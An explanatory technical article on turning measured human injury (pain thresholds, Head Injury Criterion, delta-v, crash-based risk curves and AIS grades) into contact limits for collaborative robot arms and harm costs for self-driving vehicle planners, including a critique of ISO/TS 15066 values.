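# Turning measured human injury into limits and costs for robots and self-driving vehicles

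## How an injury becomes a number a machine can act on

Robots and self-driving vehicles move close to people and can injure them on contact. To keep injuries rare and minor, engineers build numbers into the machines' software, such as a top speed near a person or a penalty for risky paths. Some of these numbers are set by convention, while others come from injury data. Researchers collect these data by pressing on volunteers until they report pain, running impact tests on crash dummies and human tissue, and studying records of real crashes.

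A robot arm that passes parts to a worker across an unfenced bench could knock the worker's hand or head at almost any moment. It needs a limit on its speed or force, set so that a knock would still do acceptably little damage. A driverless car behind a cyclist on a narrow road can overtake or stay back, and either choice carries some chance of a collision. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) points out that a vehicle that accepted no risk at all would never set off, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. The car therefore needs a number for each possible path, so that it can weigh the danger to the cyclist against the time lost behind the bicycle.

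Two kinds of software use these numbers. A controller turns a desired motion into commands to motors or brakes, many times a second; in the arm, it is the program that drives each joint as the gripper travels to the bench. A planner compares possible paths over the next few seconds and picks one, for instance a path that swings wide of the cyclist. To compare them it uses a cost function, a formula that gives each possible action a number, with the lowest number chosen. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, give a small one for holding a car to a desired path:

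$$J = C_1 \sum_{i=1}^{N} e(i)^2 + C_2 \sum_{j=1}^{N-1} |\delta(j+1) - \delta(j)|$$

Here *e(i)* is the gap between the car's predicted position and the desired path at the *i*-th of *N* moments ahead, and *δ* is the steering angle. The weights *C*₁ and *C*₂ set how much each part matters. A larger *C*₂ makes the car steer more gently but lets it drift further from the path. No term in this formula represents a person. To account for people, an engineer has to add a term that grows with injury or forbid certain actions outright.

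### From a collision to an estimate of harm

An injury is turned into a number a machine can act on in a series of steps: a physical event, a measured quantity, a probability of injury, a grade of severity, a weight, and finally a limit or a cost. Most of these steps depend on both data and human choices, though some are determined by data alone and others by choice alone.

The first step in turning injury into a number is to list the events that could cause it. For a robot arm, the main question is whether to include clamping, where the arm traps a person against a wall or a table. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2009), in *Requirements for Safe Robots*, concluded from impact tests and simulations that a blunt blow to a free head at up to about 2 metres per second is very unlikely to threaten life, however heavy the robot. If the head or chest is clamped, a heavy robot at the same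 speed could kill. An engineer who left clamping off the list would therefore approve dangerous robots.

For the car, a prediction model supplies the probability of each event. The planner that Geisslinger and colleagues built at the Technical University of Munich uses a neural network to forecast a spread of likely positions for other road users, then computes the chance that the car's path will meet theirs. The calculation accounts for uncertainty about other people's movements but not for errors in the car's sensors and steering. It also leaves out property damage, because the researchers hold that preventing injury to people must come first.

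No machine can measure an injury that has not happened yet, so engineers use a proxy, a quantity they can measure in place of the harm. For vehicles, the usual proxy is delta-v, the change in a road user's velocity during a crash. A physical quantity that stands for an injury in this way is called an injury criterion. The best known is the Head Injury Criterion, a score that crash engineers compute from the head's acceleration over time.

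Tests can show that a proxy is poorly suited to its purpose. When Haddadin and colleagues drove a 2,350 kg industrial robot into a replica of a dummy's head at 2.9 metres per second, the head score corresponded to only a 1.2% chance of serious injury. Yet the contact forces in their tests reached thousands of newtons, enough to break bones in the face. Their simulations suggested that a heavy robot could fracture the upper jaw at about 1 metre per second, though this figure is pessimistic because they assumed the stiffest contact in the literature. The head score doesn't reflect these fractures because crash researchers designed it to separate life-threatening injuries from the rest, and a broken jaw is not usually life-threatening.

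An injury risk curve then turns the physical quantity into a probability. It is a fitted function that gives the chance of an injury of a stated severity at each value of a quantity such as delta-v. This step relies most heavily on data. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted their curves to a US government database of crash reports, with one curve for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists. They deliberately left out age and sex, in line with the demands of ethics committees and the law in many countries, although including them might have made the estimates more accurate.

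Expected harm is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. If the car has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting the cyclist, and half of such collisions would cause a serious injury, the expected harm is 1 serious injury in 2,000 passes. Papers on vehicle planning usually call this risk. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses the same product, and Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues define risk as expected collision severity in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026). They add that the severity of a collision is different for each party to it, so a crash that a car's passengers barely notice can be very bad for a cyclist.

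### Grading and weighting injuries

In these calculations, "serious injury" is a technical term from the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS). The Association for the Advancement of Automotive Medicine (AAAM) first published the scale in 1969 and still maintains it, according to AAAM's *General AIS FAQs*. A trained coder looks up an injury by its type and its place in the body to find its severity grade. The NSW Agency for Clinical Innovation's *injury scoring* page lists six grades: 1 is minor, 2 moderate, 3 serious, 4 severe, 5 critical and 6 maximal. Maximal injuries are those that doctors cannot currently treat.

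A shallow cut is grade 1, and a simple crack in the skull is typically grade 2. Coders reserve grade 6 for particular injuries in the dictionary. It does not mean that the patient died, and someone may well die of an injury with a lower grade.

For a person with several injuries, researchers often use the highest grade among them, called the maximum AIS, or MAIS. Someone with a grade 2 fracture and a grade 4 chest injury has a MAIS of 4. MAIS3+ means at least one injury of grade 3 or higher. According to AAAM's *Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS)* statement, this has been the European Union's common definition of a serious road injury since January 2013.

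In the same statement, AAAM describes the scale as "consensus derived" and the severities as relative. The grades rank injuries, but they do not establish that a grade 4 injury is twice as bad as a grade 2, or that two grade 1 injuries add up to any particular severity. A planner that averaged grades would therefore be treating ranks as amounts.

Geisslinger and colleagues avoid that mistake by using a single cut-off. Their harm value, from 0 to 1, is the probability of a MAIS3+ injury. They say they did not want to judge whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. But they still make a judgement about severity by using this cut-off, because it counts every outcome from grade 3 upward equally and ignores grade 2 injuries.

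The alternative is to give each grade of injury a severity weight, a number for how much it counts relative to the other grades. A designer might count one grade 4 injury as equal to twenty grade 2 injuries, and governments make similar comparisons when they assign money values to injuries. The designer also needs a second weight to compare harm with speed and comfort. Crash records can show how often cyclists struck at a given speed are seriously hurt, but not how many seconds of delay are worth accepting to avoid a small chance of such an injury.

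Tolksdorf and colleagues observe that the choice currently falls mostly to the vehicle's designer. Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner through 2,000 simulated scenarios, weighting its ethical principles equally only as an example, and wrote that the real weights should come from a consensus among road users.

### Hard limits and costs

Once the estimate of harm exists, there are two ways to act on it. A hard limit is a bound the machine may not cross whatever it would gain. A cost is something the machine may trade off against other things. The two can lead to different actions from exactly the same estimate, as the car and the cyclist show with some invented numbers:

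| Action | Chance of collision | Chance of serious injury in a collision | Expected harm | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake now | 400 in a million | 0.5 | 200 in a million | none |
| Stay behind | 100 in a million | 0.1 | 10 in a million | 20 seconds |

Suppose the designer sets a hard limit of 100 in a million. Overtaking exceeds the limit, so the car stays behind, even if the delay were an hour.

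Suppose the designer instead gives each option a cost, with 1 point for each second of delay and 0.05 points for each one-in-a-million of expected harm. Overtaking totals 200 × 0.05 = 10 points and staying behind totals 10 × 0.05 + 20 = 20.5, so the car overtakes. If the designer raises the weight on harm to 0.2, overtaking totals 40 points and staying behind totals 22, so the car stays behind. The two options tie at a weight of about 0.105, where 20 seconds of delay balances the extra 190 in a million of expected harm from overtaking.

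Whether a hard limit is more cautious than a cost depends on the case, because a limit does not distinguish between actions whose harm falls below it. On a wider road, overtaking might carry an expected harm of 90 in a million and save only one second. Both actions now satisfy the limit, so a planner that otherwise minimizes only travel time will overtake. Under the original cost, overtaking comes to 4.5 points and staying behind to 1.5, so the car waits.

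That is a reason to use both a limit and a cost, as the Munich planner does. It first sorts the candidate paths by whether they meet several requirements, including a maximum acceptable risk, and then ranks the valid ones by a cost that adds up risk, comfort and progress. In one scenario that Geisslinger and colleagues illustrate, overtaking a group of cyclists exceeds the maximum risk, so the car stays behind them.

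Sometimes no path satisfies the limit. An arm can usually get back under a speed limit by slowing down, but a fast-moving car may have no acceptable option when a child runs out in front of it, and its software must still choose a path. In that case, the Munich planner drops comfort and progress from the formula and ranks the remaining paths by risk alone. Gerdes and Thornton describe a more general method, the soft constraint, which acts as a limit as long as some action can satisfy it and otherwise becomes a very high cost. Neither the planner's limit nor a soft constraint is a hard limit as defined above, because the machine may cross it when it has no alternative.

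Gerdes and Thornton warn that if engineers give collisions a cost many orders of magnitude larger than the others, the optimisation becomes numerically unstable and can produce jerky or extreme commands. Hard limits have a drawback too. In Gerdes and Thornton's simulation of a car that meets an obstacle in its lane, hard limits on both lane boundaries make the car stop and stay there, blocking the traffic behind it. With soft constraints, the car goes around the obstacle when the way is clear.

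Gerdes and Thornton also doubt that a car should estimate injuries at all. Its sensors may misclassify an object or miss a person's posture, so they question the value of detailed injury calculations based on that data. They would have the car follow three rules, in order of priority. It must not hit a pedestrian or cyclist. It must not hit another vehicle, unless avoiding it would break the first rule. It must not hit anything else, unless avoiding it would break one of the first two.

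This removes several doubtful links from the chain, but someone must still decide what chance of a collision counts as breaking a rule, because every path has some chance of one. The rules alone also do not distinguish a bump at walking pace from a crash at full speed, a difference that injury data can measure.

### From crash tests to robot arms

Car crash research supplied the first of these measures, and robotics engineers adopted them in the 2000s, when they began designing arms to work beside people without fences. In 2004 two research groups applied the Head Injury Criterion to robot impacts. Both used the wrong unit of acceleration, according to Haddadin and colleagues, who later published a correction. Haddadin's group then took a 14 kg arm to the German Automobile Club's crash-test centre and ran it into a standard crash dummy at up to 2 metres per second. Every injury score fell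 in the lowest quarter of the safest band used for rating cars.

The industrial standard at the time, ISO 10218 of 2006, required a robot arm sharing space with a person to stay within 0.25 metres per second, 80 watts of power or 150 newtons of force. Haddadin and colleagues objected that these figures had no basis in biomechanics and were more than ten times too strict for blunt impacts. Their institute had developed the arm, so they had an interest in looser limits. They acknowledged that the low speed was also meant to give people time to get out of the way.

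After its injury tests, the group proposed software that caps a robot arm's speed (Haddadin, Haddadin and colleagues, 2012, *On Making Robots Understand Safety*). The cap depends on the shape of the part that might strike someone and on its reflected mass, which is the arm's effective mass at the point of contact.

The current standard for industrial robot applications, published in February 2025 (ISO, 2025), incorporates an earlier specification for robots that work alongside people. It covers a mode called power and force limiting, in which arms usually run without fences and may touch the worker, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions. Car crash tests usually begin at about 10 metres per second, far above the speed of most arms, and the injury scores developed from them barely measure harm as minor as a pinched finger or a bruised forearm. For such mild contacts, researchers used the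 point at which a person first reports pain.

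## Measuring pain and setting a contact limit

To set limits for robot arms, researchers measure the pain threshold, which is the lowest force or pressure that a person reports as painful. They measure it for both clamping and impacts. In clamping, the force builds up slowly and then stays. In an impact, the arm strikes a body part that can move away, so the force peaks and fades within a fraction of a second. People can usually take more force in an impact than in clamping before it hurts.

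The shape of the robot part matters as well. A broad, padded surface spreads the load, and whether it hurts depends mainly on the total force, which engineers measure in newtons (N). Ten newtons is about the weight of a one-litre bottle of water. A narrow edge concentrates the load, and then the peak pressure matters more, in newtons per square centimetre (N/cm²). Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, combine the two into one rule for the largest force *F* that a contact area *A* may transmit:

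$$F(A) = \min(\hat{p}A,\ \hat{F})$$

Here *p̂* is the pressure limit and *F̂* is the force limit. With a pressure limit of 100 N/cm², a contact area of half a square centimetre may carry up to 50 N. The allowed force grows with the area until it reaches the force limit, then stays there. Nobody knows beforehand at what area this happens, so engineers have to check a robot against both limits, and researchers have to measure both.

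### Pressing and striking volunteers

Researchers had measured pain tolerance for robot design since the 1990s. In 2014, the University of Mainz finished an unusually large study. The German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), the umbrella body of the insurers that cover German workers, paid for it. According to DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*, 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66 took part, 57 of them men and 40 of them metalworkers. A machine called an algometer pushed a small probe against 29 points on the body with steadily rising force, while a film on the probe recorded the pressure. The researchers recorded the lowest value that each person felt as pain.

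Thresholds differed widely from person to person. At the chewing muscle, the median was 15 N, and the 10th and 90th percentiles were 9 N and 26 N. At the pad of the index finger, the median was 58 N, and the same percentiles were 35 N and 102 N. Men and metalworkers had higher thresholds, while age made little difference. The presses left only 16 small bruises in 12,047 measurements. DGUV concluded that pain thresholds are a safe limit for clamping healthy people, but warned that the results do not readily apply to sick people.

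A second German laboratory, the Fraunhofer Institute for Factory Operation and Automation (Fraunhofer IFF) in Magdeburg, tested 112 people at 28 points on the body between 2015 and 2019. For clamping, its researchers used the same algometer system as the Mainz researchers. An operator turned a crank to drive the probe forward by a millimetre a second. The volunteer held a switch and pushed it to its last position as soon as the pressure became slightly painful, which made the probe spring back.

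To measure pain from impacts, the group built a pendulum that swung a weight of roughly 6 or 16 kg into a strapped-down body part at up to 1.25 metres per second. The operator raised the speed with each blow, by 0.05 metres per second on most of the body and 0.01 on the head, until the volunteer said "stop". The pain threshold lay between the last painless blow and the first painful one, so the researchers recorded the midpoint. If a blow of 80 N did not hurt and one of 90 N did, they recorded 85 N. Volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so that they would not notice a blow coming and tense their muscles.

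The Fraunhofer group used two probes. The pressure limits came from tests with an aluminium square, 14 mm across with rounded edges, which represented the semi-sharp parts of a robot. The force limits came from tests with a foam disc, 30 mm across, which represented the blunt parts.

Physicians screened the volunteers and turned away anyone with a condition that might cause complications or distort the results. They also ruled out testing the neck muscle, because nerves that control vital functions run close to it and a volunteer struck there might briefly lose consciousness and fall. The researchers did not test the chest muscle in women, out of respect for personal boundaries, so the limit for that point comes only from men.

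The group had no impact tests on the neck, so it had to infer a limit from another muscle. Behrens and Pliske scaled up the results for the chewing muscle and got 80 N for a blunt impact. In a later analysis, the group scaled up the results for the temple instead, which raised the neck limit by more than a third, to 110 N.

Han, Park and colleagues later ran trials at Kyung Hee University in South Korea, described in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds in Physical Contact Situations* (2022). They pressed on 40 men in their twenties at all 29 points, including the neck. They recorded the force at which each man first felt pain, then kept pressing until he could bear no more.

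A second Kyung Hee trial, *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety in worker-robot collaborative operations* (2024), used a pendulum of about 13 kg to strike the upper arms and thighs of 37 men aged 19 to 32. The researchers avoided hands and hips because they might fracture. They left the struck limb free to move, as it would be in a factory, and measured higher thresholds than the Fraunhofer group had. They attributed the difference partly to the Fraunhofer straps and the smaller surface of the Fraunhofer probe, and thought the probe's material and the mix of men and women probably contributed too. The pain threshold measured for a given muscle therefore depends on how the laboratory sets up the test.

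### From a spread of thresholds to one limit

A standard needs one number for each body point, although people's thresholds differ severalfold. The Fraunhofer group fitted a curve to the thresholds at each point, from which anyone can read off a limit for a chosen share of people. For points where it found no reliable difference between men and women, the curve is

$$\ln y = b_0 + a \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

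Here *y* is a force or pressure, and *q* is the share of people whose threshold lies at or below it. When *q* is one half, the last term is zero, so *y* equals *e* to the power *b*₀, the median threshold. The number *a* describes how much thresholds differ between people.

For a blunt impact on the forehead, the group estimated *b*₀ at 4.50 and *a* at 0.42. To find the 75th percentile, put *q* at 0.75. The fraction is then 3 and its logarithm is 1.10, so ln *y* is 4.50 + 0.42 × 1.10 = 4.96, and *y* is about 143 N. Other percentiles follow in the same way:

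| Share of people already in pain (*q*) | ln(*q*/(1−*q*)) | Force on the forehead |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −2.94 | 26 N |
| 25% | −1.10 | 57 N |
| 50% | 0 | 90 N |
| 75% | 1.10 | 143 N |

ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 specification for robots that work alongside people, sets its pain limits at the 75th percentile of the subjects' pain thresholds. Three quarters of the subjects feel pain at or below the limit, so it protects only the least sensitive quarter. A limit that spared 95% of people would be 26 N, less than a fifth of the specification's limit.

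Behrens and Pliske trace the percentile to ISO/TS 15066 and to DGUV's guidance for German workplaces. The Fraunhofer group kept it because ISO/TS 15066 already used it for clamping by semi-sharp parts. The Kyung Hee researchers defend the choice by citing the few injuries in their pendulum trial, where two of 148 series of blows reddened the skin and none left a bruise.

That is weak support. Each man stopped at his own threshold, so the most sensitive men never received a blow at the group's 75th percentile. The injury count cannot show what such a blow would do to them. The count also covers only injury, while the Fraunhofer group reads the specification as forbidding any strain beyond the onset of pain. If that is the aim, a limit at which most people are in pain is too high.

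The 143 N figure is also uncertain. Only 20 people took part in the forehead impact tests, and the group's 95% confidence interval for the 75th percentile runs from 90 to 240 N.

At more than half of the body points, the Fraunhofer group did find that men had higher thresholds than women. There it added a term to the curve:

$$\ln y = b_0 + b_1 x + a \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

The new quantity *x* is the share of men in the workforce, from 0 to 1, and *b*₁ is the size of the sex effect. Setting a limit therefore requires deciding which workforce it is for. The group assumed 70% men, though it noted that women make up less than 30% of the workforce in European manufacturing.

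This assumption strongly affects the limit for the breastbone. For a blunt impact there, the group estimated *b*₀ at 4.02, *b*₁ at 0.55 and *a* at 0.29. These values put the 75th percentile at 77 N for a workforce of women only, 101 N for one that is half men, 113 N for 70% men and 133 N for men only. Assuming 70% men therefore raises the limit by almost half compared with one set for women only.

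About 63% of men and 92% of women feel pain at 113 N, according to the same curve. Pain tests alone don't settle whether it is fair to give both groups the same limit.

The tests may also have missed some sex differences. The group counted the sex effect at a body point only if it was statistically significant in at least two of the four kinds of test, and otherwise set it to zero. The forehead did not meet this standard, but the impact tests there involved only ten women and ten men. The group cites an estimate that a study needs at least 41 of each to have a 70% chance of detecting a sex difference. The single forehead limit for both sexes may therefore reflect the small sample more than a real similarity.

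### Why the laboratories disagree

The Fraunhofer group checked its procedure against the Mainz study by repeating the clamping tests on a control group of 11 people with the same square probe. The forces roughly agreed, but the Mainz pressures were on average nearly three times as high across all the points. At the abdomen, the 90th percentile pressure was 335 N/cm² in the Mainz study and 49 N/cm² in the control group.

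The Mainz pressure for the abdomen, 335 N/cm², is also hard to reconcile with the force threshold of 36 N that the Mainz researchers reported for the same place. The probe's face measures about 2 cm², and the soft tissue of the belly should spread a load fairly evenly across it. If even 1 cm² of the probe pressed at that pressure, the total force would be about 335 N.

The Fraunhofer group has doubts about how the Mainz team processed its pressure readings. The film did not cover the whole face of the probe, so both laboratories had to estimate the missing values from neighbouring ones. The Fraunhofer group then scaled its estimates so that the pressures added up to the measured force. It found no report that the Mainz team had validated its method, but it did not validate its own either, because it ran out of money for the computer simulation that would have tested it.

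Two smaller problems complicate the comparison, but neither seems large enough to explain the sevenfold gap. The Mainz researchers seem to have mislabelled some results, since values they published in 2019 as 80th percentiles are identical to their earlier 90th percentiles. Eleven people is also a small sample for estimating a 90th percentile.

Later measurements support the lower figures. A South Korean team used the same kind of probe to test 90 men at 15 points and obtained pressures much closer to Fraunhofer's. Han and colleagues then found that three quarters of their men felt pain in the abdomen at or below 39 N/cm², compared with 40 N/cm² for the Fraunhofer control group. ISO/TS 15066, which took its clamping pressures from the Mainz study, allows 140 N/cm² for the abdomen.

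Another reason to doubt the higher numbers is that they conflict with the usual finding that people tolerate more pressure in a brief impact than in slow clamping. When Behrens and Pliske compared the Mainz clamping pressures with their own impact pressures, people appeared to tolerate less pressure in an impact at most body points. At the abdomen, the impact limit was only 0.4 times the clamping limit. The conflict disappears when the control group's clamping pressures replace those from Mainz. Behrens and Pliske concluded that the Mainz limits do not represent people's actual pain thresholds, and urged standards committees to use the Fraunhofer values instead.

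An engineer who tests a gripper's edge against the 140 N/cm² limit for the abdomen could approve more than three times the pressure at which most volunteers in the two later trials felt pain.

### Pain or injury as the line

Behrens and Zimmermann (2021) write in *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards* that the force limits in ISO/TS 15066 came instead from a literature survey and that nobody had verified them in experiments on people. For impacts, the specification doubles the clamping limit. In the Fraunhofer tests, the ratio of the impact limit to the clamping limit ranged from 1.1 at the temple to 2.8 at the end joint of the index finger, so doubling is too generous for the temple and too strict for the finger.

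It is unclear what harm these force limits are meant to prevent. The Fraunhofer group treats them as provisional pain limits, while the Kyung Hee researchers describe the impact forces from their pendulum trial as limits for the onset of injury. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* allows a limit to be based on either the pain threshold or the onset of injury, depending on the risk of a collision in a given workplace. DGUV defines the onset of injury as swelling or a minor bruise.

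The table compares the clamping forces in ISO/TS 15066 with the third quartiles (75th percentiles) from the two laboratories. The laboratories used blunt probes of different shapes and materials, so small differences between the pain columns mean little.

| Body point | ISO/TS 15066 limit | Pain begins, Fraunhofer | Pain begins, Kyung Hee | Most the men could bear, Kyung Hee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
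| Forehead | 130 N | 100 N | 111 N | 413 N |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 60 N | 37 N | 149 N |
| Hip bone | 180 N | 100 N | 67 N | 178 N |
| Index finger pad | 140 N | 160 N | 157 N | 529 N |
| Back of the hand | 140 N | 140 N | 96 N | 460 N |
| Thigh | 220 N | 160 N | 87 N | 261 N |

The specification is too strict at the finger pad and too lenient at the hip bone. Its finger-pad limit is slightly stricter than the 75th percentile in either laboratory. Its hip-bone limit is 180 N, but three quarters of the young men in the Korean trial had reached the most pain they could bear by 178 N.

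The Fraunhofer group itself doubts that contact limits should be set at the onset of pain. Early findings suggest that bruising or swelling starts at roughly three times the force at which pain starts. Since the peak force of an impact rises roughly in proportion to speed, a pain limit could hold a robot arm to about a third of the speed at which it would begin to bruise someone. The group expects such limits to make robots slow and has called for a wider discussion of whether the lost productivity is justified. The factor of three is uncertain, because the group reports that only one pilot study had examined the onset of injury in more than one person.

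Han and colleagues go further and propose the maximum bearable pain as the limit. They defined it as the point where a man felt he could not endure more, or that continuing might injure him. In the table, the forces at that point are about three to five times those at which pain began. Only a few men bruised, and a specialist judged that none needed hospital treatment. The researchers conclude that robots could work faster with little added risk.

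The report of that trial is inconsistent about bruising. Its text says there were no skin or blood-vessel reactions of grade 3 or above on the researchers' own scale, where grade 3 means severe reddening or purple patches, but its photo captions label two cases as grade 3. The men were also young and healthy, had agreed to the pain and could end it at any moment, whereas a worker whose hand is trapped by a robot hasn't agreed to it and may not be able to stop the machine. Even if a limit set at the maximum bearable pain prevented all injuries, it would still allow robots to cause severe pain by accident.

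The main reason to set the contact limit at pain is that pain is a harm in its own right. People also feel it before tissue is damaged, so a pain limit leaves a margin against injury. None of the 112 people in the Fraunhofer tests suffered even a slight injury. However, pain is harder to verify than a bruise, because researchers have to rely on volunteers to report it. Pain depends on emotion and attention as well as on force, and a volunteer may stop a test too early or too late.

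KAN (2014), the German commission that represents occupational safety in the writing of standards, raised a related objection. It had asked Fraunhofer IFF to survey research published since 1945. Of the 1,036 papers the institute assessed, only 37 were relevant to the risks from robots that work beside people. The survey proposed two new grades of severity below the existing ones. H, for harmless, would cover contact that causes no pain. S0 would begin at the onset of pain and cover small bruises and swellings that heal fully without treatment.

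KAN objected to using pain in this way. It argued that standards should define such categories by the physical load that causes the pain, with values established by research. This is more practical because an inspector can measure force on a factory floor but not pain. However, a committee still has to choose which effect it wants to prevent, and in how many people, to decide that a category ends at 100 N rather than 300 N.

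### The limits in the current standard

The current standard, ISO's *Robotics* (ISO 10218-2:2025), includes most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066, according to its introduction. The contact limits are in Annex M, which ISO labels "informative", meaning that it offers guidance but does not itself impose requirements. The main text has its own sections on limiting power and force and on checking biomechanical limits.

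The public preview of the standard leaves out the pages with the limits, so it does not show whether they changed. IBF Solutions confirms that the new edition contains both pressure and force limits, but gives no values. According to DGUV, the standards committees have received the Fraunhofer results and will take them into account "in the next revision", which could mean the 2025 edition or the one after it. An engineer should therefore compare Annex M with the 2016 table before assuming it contains either the old limits or the Fraunhofer ones.

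The answer has mattered more since 7 September 2026, when the European Union listed the standard in its Official Journal. According to IBF Solutions, if a manufacturer applies the standard, its machine is now legally presumed to meet the EU safety requirements that the standard covers.

The new limits also require new stiffness values for the test equipment. To test a robot, an inspector lets it strike or squeeze a measuring device that imitates the stiffness of the body part in question. ISO/TS 15066 specifies those stiffness values, and Behrens and Zimmermann trace them to the same unverified literature survey as the force limits. They warn that using the new limits with the old stiffness values would give wrong results and could endanger workers. They derived new stiffness values from the Fraunhofer impact tests.

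Even verified limits would hold only for the places and people that the researchers tested. Sensitivity to pain varies within small areas of skin, so a limit measured at one point on the thigh may not suit the rest of the thigh. All the volunteers were healthy, and nearly all were of working age. This fits the ISO standard, which excludes medical and household robots and any setting open to the public or to non-working adults. A robot that hands medicine to patients in a care home would need limits from tests on people much more like them.

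## Estimating the chance of injury from crash data

Researchers can't seriously injure volunteers, so they study fractures, brain injuries and deaths using animals, cadavers, crash dummies and records of real crashes. A planner needs this evidence expressed as a probability, such as the chance of serious injury if the car hits a cyclist at a given speed.

### The Head Injury Criterion

The Head Injury Criterion (HIC) comes from laboratory tests. According to the University of British Columbia's wiki, this work began in 1943, when E. S. Gurdjian and J. E. Webster of Wayne State University studied head injuries in dogs. From 1961, Gurdjian and H. R. Lissner used cadavers. They drew a curve by hand through drop-test results, relating the head's front-to-back acceleration to its duration. This Wayne State Tolerance Curve shows that a head can withstand a very high acceleration only briefly, and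 a lower one for longer.

In 1971, a researcher named Versace developed the modern formula to match the curve:

$$\mathrm{HIC} = \max_{t_1,\,t_2}\left\{(t_2-t_1)\left[\frac{1}{t_2-t_1}\int_{t_1}^{t_2} a(t)\,dt\right]^{2.5}\right\}$$

Here *a(t)* is the head's acceleration in *g*, multiples of the acceleration due to gravity, and *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the start and end of a time window in seconds. The part in square brackets is the mean acceleration during the window, which the formula raises to the power 2.5 and multiplies by the window's length. The score is the highest value this gives for any window up to a maximum length.

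If a head undergoes a constant 60 *g* for 15 milliseconds, the score is 0.015 × 60^2.5, or about 418. At 80 *g* it is about 859, so a third more acceleration roughly doubles the score. The US standard for frontal crash tests allows an adult dummy a score of up to 700 over windows of at most 15 milliseconds, so only the 60 *g* blow would pass.

The exponent also magnifies mistakes. The early robot studies that Haddadin and colleagues corrected had entered acceleration in metres per second squared instead of *g*, which made the acceleration values 9.81 times too large and the scores about 300 times too large.

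The score also depends on the maximum window length. An older version of the US limit was 1,000 over windows of up to 36 milliseconds. A constant 60 *g* lasting 36 milliseconds scores 1,004 under that rule and just fails. Under the newer rule it scores 418, because the window can be no longer than 15 milliseconds.

A score becomes useful for estimating harm once researchers attach a probability of injury to it. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *The Head Injury Criterion* cites estimates that a score of 1,000 carries a 16% to 18% chance of a life-threatening head injury. A car that just met the old limit of 1,000 would still have exposed a real occupant to that risk. Tests can supply the probability, but regulators had to decide whether to accept it. At 1,500, the report cites a 56% apparent risk of skull fracture or brain damage, which the original researchers considered too high.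 The figures for 1,000 and 1,500 describe different injuries, so they are not points on one curve.

### Delta-v

A driverless car can estimate the masses, speeds and directions in a collision with a cyclist, which are enough to calculate delta-v. It can't measure the acceleration of the cyclist's head, as engineers can with an accelerometer in a dummy, or predict whether the head will hit the bonnet, the windscreen or the road.

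The calculation uses conservation of momentum, the rule that the total of mass times velocity stays the same in a collision. Suppose road users A and B travel along the same line, collide and then move together at a common velocity *u*:

$$m_A v_A + m_B v_B = (m_A + m_B)\,u$$

The change in A's velocity is *u* − *v*_A, which works out as

$$u - v_A = \frac{m_B}{m_A+m_B}\,(v_B - v_A)$$

Each party's delta-v is therefore the speed at which the two approach each other, multiplied by the other party's share of the total mass. If a 1,500 kg car at 50 km/h hits a standing 75 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian's speed changes by 50 × 1,500/1,575, or about 48 km/h. The car's speed changes by 50 × 75/1,575, or about 2 km/h. In a head-on crash between a 1,000 kg car and a 2,000 kg car, each at 50 km/h, the lighter car has a delta-v of 67 km/h and the heavier car 33 km/h.

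Geisslinger and colleagues use a version that also covers collisions at an angle *α*. With *w* for the relative speed of the two road users, it amounts to

$$w = \sqrt{(v_A - v_B\cos\alpha)^2 + (v_B\sin\alpha)^2}, \qquad \Delta v_A = \frac{m_B\,w}{m_A+m_B}$$

The first bracket is the difference in speed along A's direction of travel, and the second is B's speed across it.

Both versions assume that the two colliding bodies move off together. A pedestrian gains less speed than the formula predicts when glancing off the corner of a car, and more when bouncing forward off the bonnet. Delta-v also leaves out how long the change in velocity takes, although the Wayne State curve shows that duration matters. Crumple zones and seat belts spread the change over a longer time, so a belted driver can survive a delta-v that would kill a pedestrian. This is a good reason to fit separate curves for people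 inside and outside vehicles.

### Fitting a curve to crash records

Crash records show who was hurt at which speed. Researchers usually turn them into a risk curve with logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. For example, *Influence of impact speed estimation errors on pedestrian fatality risk curves* (Rosén and Sander, 2012) uses records of 490 pedestrians aged 15 or over who were hit by the front of a passenger car in Germany between 1999 and 2007, 36 of whom died. The records come from the German In-Depth Accident Study (GIDAS), whose investigators collect evidence at the crash scene.

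For each pedestrian, the data contain the car's impact speed *v* in km/h and whether the person died. The curve has the form

$$P(v) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+bv)}}$$

A computer finds the values of *a* and *b* that make the recorded deaths and survivals most probable. For these pedestrians, the values are *a* = −6.9 and *b* = 0.090. At 50 km/h, *a* + *bv* is −6.9 + 4.5 = −2.4, so the probability of death is 1/(1 + e^2.4), or about 8%. At 30 km/h it is about 1.5%.

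The number *b* determines how quickly the odds of death, the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving, rise with speed. Each extra 10 km/h multiplies the odds by e^0.9, or about 2.5. The number *a* sets the level of the whole curve. Half of the pedestrians would die at a speed of −*a*/*b*, about 77 km/h.

A logistic curve never reaches zero, so this one gives a 0.1% chance of death at an impact speed of zero, even though such an impact can't kill anyone. The error doesn't matter in a study of fatal crashes, but a designer shouldn't use the low-speed end of such a curve to judge the risk from a bump at walking pace.

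### The Munich harm model

The harm model in the Munich planner has the same form, with delta-v in place of impact speed:

$$H = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,c_0 - c_1\Delta v - c_{\mathrm{area}}}}$$

*H* is the planner's harm value, the probability of a MAIS3+ injury. The coefficients come from the US Crash Report Sampling System, with separate sets for people inside and outside vehicles. A larger *c*₀ lowers the whole curve, and a larger *c*₁ makes harm rise faster with delta-v. *c*_area depends on which part of the vehicle is hit.

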